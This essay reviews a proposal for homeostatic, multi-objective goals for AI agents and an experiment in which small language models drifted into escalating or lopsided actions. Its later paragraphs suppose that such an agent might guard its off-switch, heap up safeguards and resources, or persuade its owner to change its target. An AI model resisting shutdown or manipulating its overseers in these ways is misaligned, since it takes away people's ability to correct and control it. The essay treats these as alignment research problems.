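Some AI safety researchers hope to model agents' goals on homeostasis. A standard worry is that an agent told to make paperclips would never have enough, and so would take resources from everything else. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving agents several targets, each with a range that counts as enough, and penalising the squared deviation from each, so that too much is penalised as heavily as too little. An agent asked for 100 paperclips would stop at about 100, and one with several needs would turn to whichever was furthest from its target, because eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

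This restricts which goals an agent can have, whereas the miser's goal of a million coins could still be written as an expected state. Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more readily. They would rest once their needs were met, and since their designers would build them to expect changes of set point, they would have less reason to plan indefinitely for the present one. The open problems he lists include targets that are impossible to meet, which would always be the furthest from satisfied and could take up all the agent's effort.

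*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue goals of this kind. In the simplest homeostatic task, a model controls one number by choosing how much to add at each step. A random change between −5 and +3 follows, averaging −1, so adding about one unit per step keeps the number steady. The model receives one point for each unit it adds and no penalty while the number stays within 10 of its target. At 11 above the target, the penalty is 110 points per step. Other tasks involved two such numbers, a renewable resource, and two totals that the model had to increase evenly. Two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played ten runs of 100 steps on each task and could see all earlier steps.

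Some runs succeeded throughout. In many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong, although its context window was far from full. It added ever larger amounts, neglected one of the two numbers, or fell into a repetitive pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser because the models drifted towards maximising a single quantity even when this lowered their scores.

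The escalation may look like maximisation but have another cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose themselves suggest that the model could be imitating itself by continuing the pattern of its past actions. A text predictor that sees the sequence 2, 3, 4, 5 is likely to continue with 6, regardless of how that affects its score. Experimenters could check this by showing the model the same current state with a different record of earlier actions, or with none, since the task doesn't require the record. If the escalation disappeared, imitation would be the better explanation. The points for adding units also complicate the result, because they give the model something to maximise in a task meant to test whether it stays in range.

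Both models are small and date from 2024, so the failure rates may not carry over to current systems. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different problem. It tested language-model agents on 828 cases in simulated economic settings, without homeostatic targets, and agents that initially complied with safety constraints didn't always keep complying under sustained pressure. Neither study shows whether an agent that reliably pursued homeostatic targets would be safe.

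An agent that acts to keep a variable in range may not stop once it gets there. It can't be certain that the variable is in range or will stay there, and it can nearly always do something to become more certain. An agent whose target is 100 paperclips could count them again, install cameras and then guard the cameras. Having several needs doesn't prevent this, because the agent could build another machine to guard the paperclips while it attended to its other needs.

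Suppose an agent has to keep a room at 20 °C and its penalty is the squared deviation. On one day in a hundred the power fails and the room spends the day at 10 °C, a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is 1 per day. A backup battery that works 99 times in 100 cuts this to 0.01, and a second battery cuts it to 0.0001. If batteries cost the agent nothing, it always has a reason to add another. If each one carries a single penalty of 0.05 for using resources, the number depends on how far ahead the agent looks:

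| Battery | Penalty saved over one day | Penalty saved over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 990 |
| Second | 0.0099 | 9.9 |
| Third | 0.000099 | 0.099 |
| Fourth | 0.00000099 | 0.00099 |

With the same set point of 20 °C, an agent that plans for one day buys one battery, and an agent that plans for 1,000 days buys three. The cost of resources and the length of its plans limit the agent, and a designer could impose either limit on an agent with a different kind of goal. An ordinary thermostat is harmless mainly because it doesn't plan.

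If the interruption comes from a person who switches the agent off, the same calculation gives the agent a reason to protect the switch. Pihlakas proposes that the agent should expect its set points to change. But an agent that judges the future by its present set point has a reason to prevent the change, while one that uses whatever set point it will have then may try to obtain one that is easy to meet. For example, if the room is at 15 °C, it could persuade its owner to ask for 15 °C. Pihlakas recognises both dangers and says that an agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor bring them about, but he leaves the details to future work.
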